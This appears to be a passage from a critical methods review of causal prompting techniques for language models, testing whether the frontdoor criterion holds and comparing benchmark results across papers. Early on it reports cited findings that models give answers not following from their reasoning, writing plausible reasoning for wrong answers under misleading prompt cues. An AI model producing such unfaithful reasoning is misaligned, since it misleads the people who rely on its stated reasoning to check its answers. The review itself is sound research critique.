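The frontdoor criterion requires the written reasoning to intercept every directed path from the prompt to the answer. But a language model still has the prompt in its context when it writes the answer, so the prompt can also affect the answer directly. Research that the papers cite as motivation suggests that this happens. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that a model's answer doesn't necessarily follow from its reasoning. Li and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which misleading cues in prompts reduced accuracy by up to 36%, while the models wrote plausible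 reasoning for the wrong answers.

Suppose a prompt either does or doesn't contain the remark "I think the answer is B", and each version occurs half the time. The remark doesn't affect the written reasoning, but it raises the share of B answers from 20% to 60%, a true effect of 40 percentage points. In the frontdoor formula, P(m | x) is the same for both versions, and the inner sum averages the 20% and the 60%. The formula therefore gives a 40% share of B answers for both versions, so the estimated effect is zero.

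Someone trying to remove bias might welcome that result, since in this example the formula gives only the effect that passes through the reasoning. A method could reasonably aim for that effect, but its paper would have to state that aim, and the method would need the sum over x', which Causal Prompting replaces with similar examples and the later methods omit.

The criterion also requires that there be no open backdoor path between the prompt and the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the hidden bias may affect the reasoning too, but leave out the arrow for this effect to keep the graph simple. They defend this by observing that models often reason correctly at first and go wrong in the last step. In the jewellery example, however, the mistake is in the written reasoning. The model calculates both profits correctly but then writes that the merchant should choose whichever purchase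 will be worth more.

### What would support each claim

The evidence that deconfounded prompts improve answers is encouraging but uneven, partly because baselines vary so much between papers. On school mathematics with Llama 3.1, Li and colleagues report 30.8% for a majority vote and 38.1% for a single chain. Zhang and colleagues' majority vote reached 82.4% with the older Llama 3, higher than the 79.7% that Li and colleagues report for their own method. On HotpotQA with Llama 3, Zhao and colleagues report 42.7% for Causal Prompting, while the original paper reports 58.5%. Different questions and prompts may explain some of these differences. With GPT-3.5, Li and colleagues found that the older Causal Prompting did better than their method on school mathematics and commonsense questions, but worse on most of the other tasks.

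Ren and colleagues report higher scores than every baseline on restaurant and laptop reviews, but their tests of individual components are hard to interpret. In those tests, the full method scores 90.2 on restaurant reviews in the columns labelled implicit sentiment, but the main results list 71.6. The 90.2 matches the method's score on altered reviews.

A convincing test of accuracy would give every method the same number of generated answers and the same corrected examples, and choose cut-offs on questions not used in the test. It would also use current models, since most of these comparisons used GPT-3.5 or small open models.

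Checking a causal effect on the model's own output is easier, because the prompt can be run many times and the answers counted. The jewellery example allows a rough check, where the model answered 125 in 18 of its 40 direct runs, or 45%, with a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Causal Prompting estimates P(Ŷ = 125 | do(x)) at 75.5%, which is a better guide to the right answer but a poor estimate of how often this prompt makes the model answer 125.

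A researcher could test whether the reasoning carries the prompt's whole effect on the answer by editing either the prompt or the reasoning while keeping the other fixed. If adding a remark such as "I think the answer is B" to the prompt changes the answer when the reasoning stays the same, the frontdoor criterion fails.

The best test of claims about the outcome Y would use simulated data with a known confounder and a mediator that varies independently of it. Researchers could train a network on these data and compare its estimates with the results of interventions in the simulation. They would also need a second network with the same architecture and training, but without the sum over x'. If the complete network recovered the interventional probabilities and the second returned P(y | x), that would be evidence that the frontdoor formula was responsible for the correct estimates.
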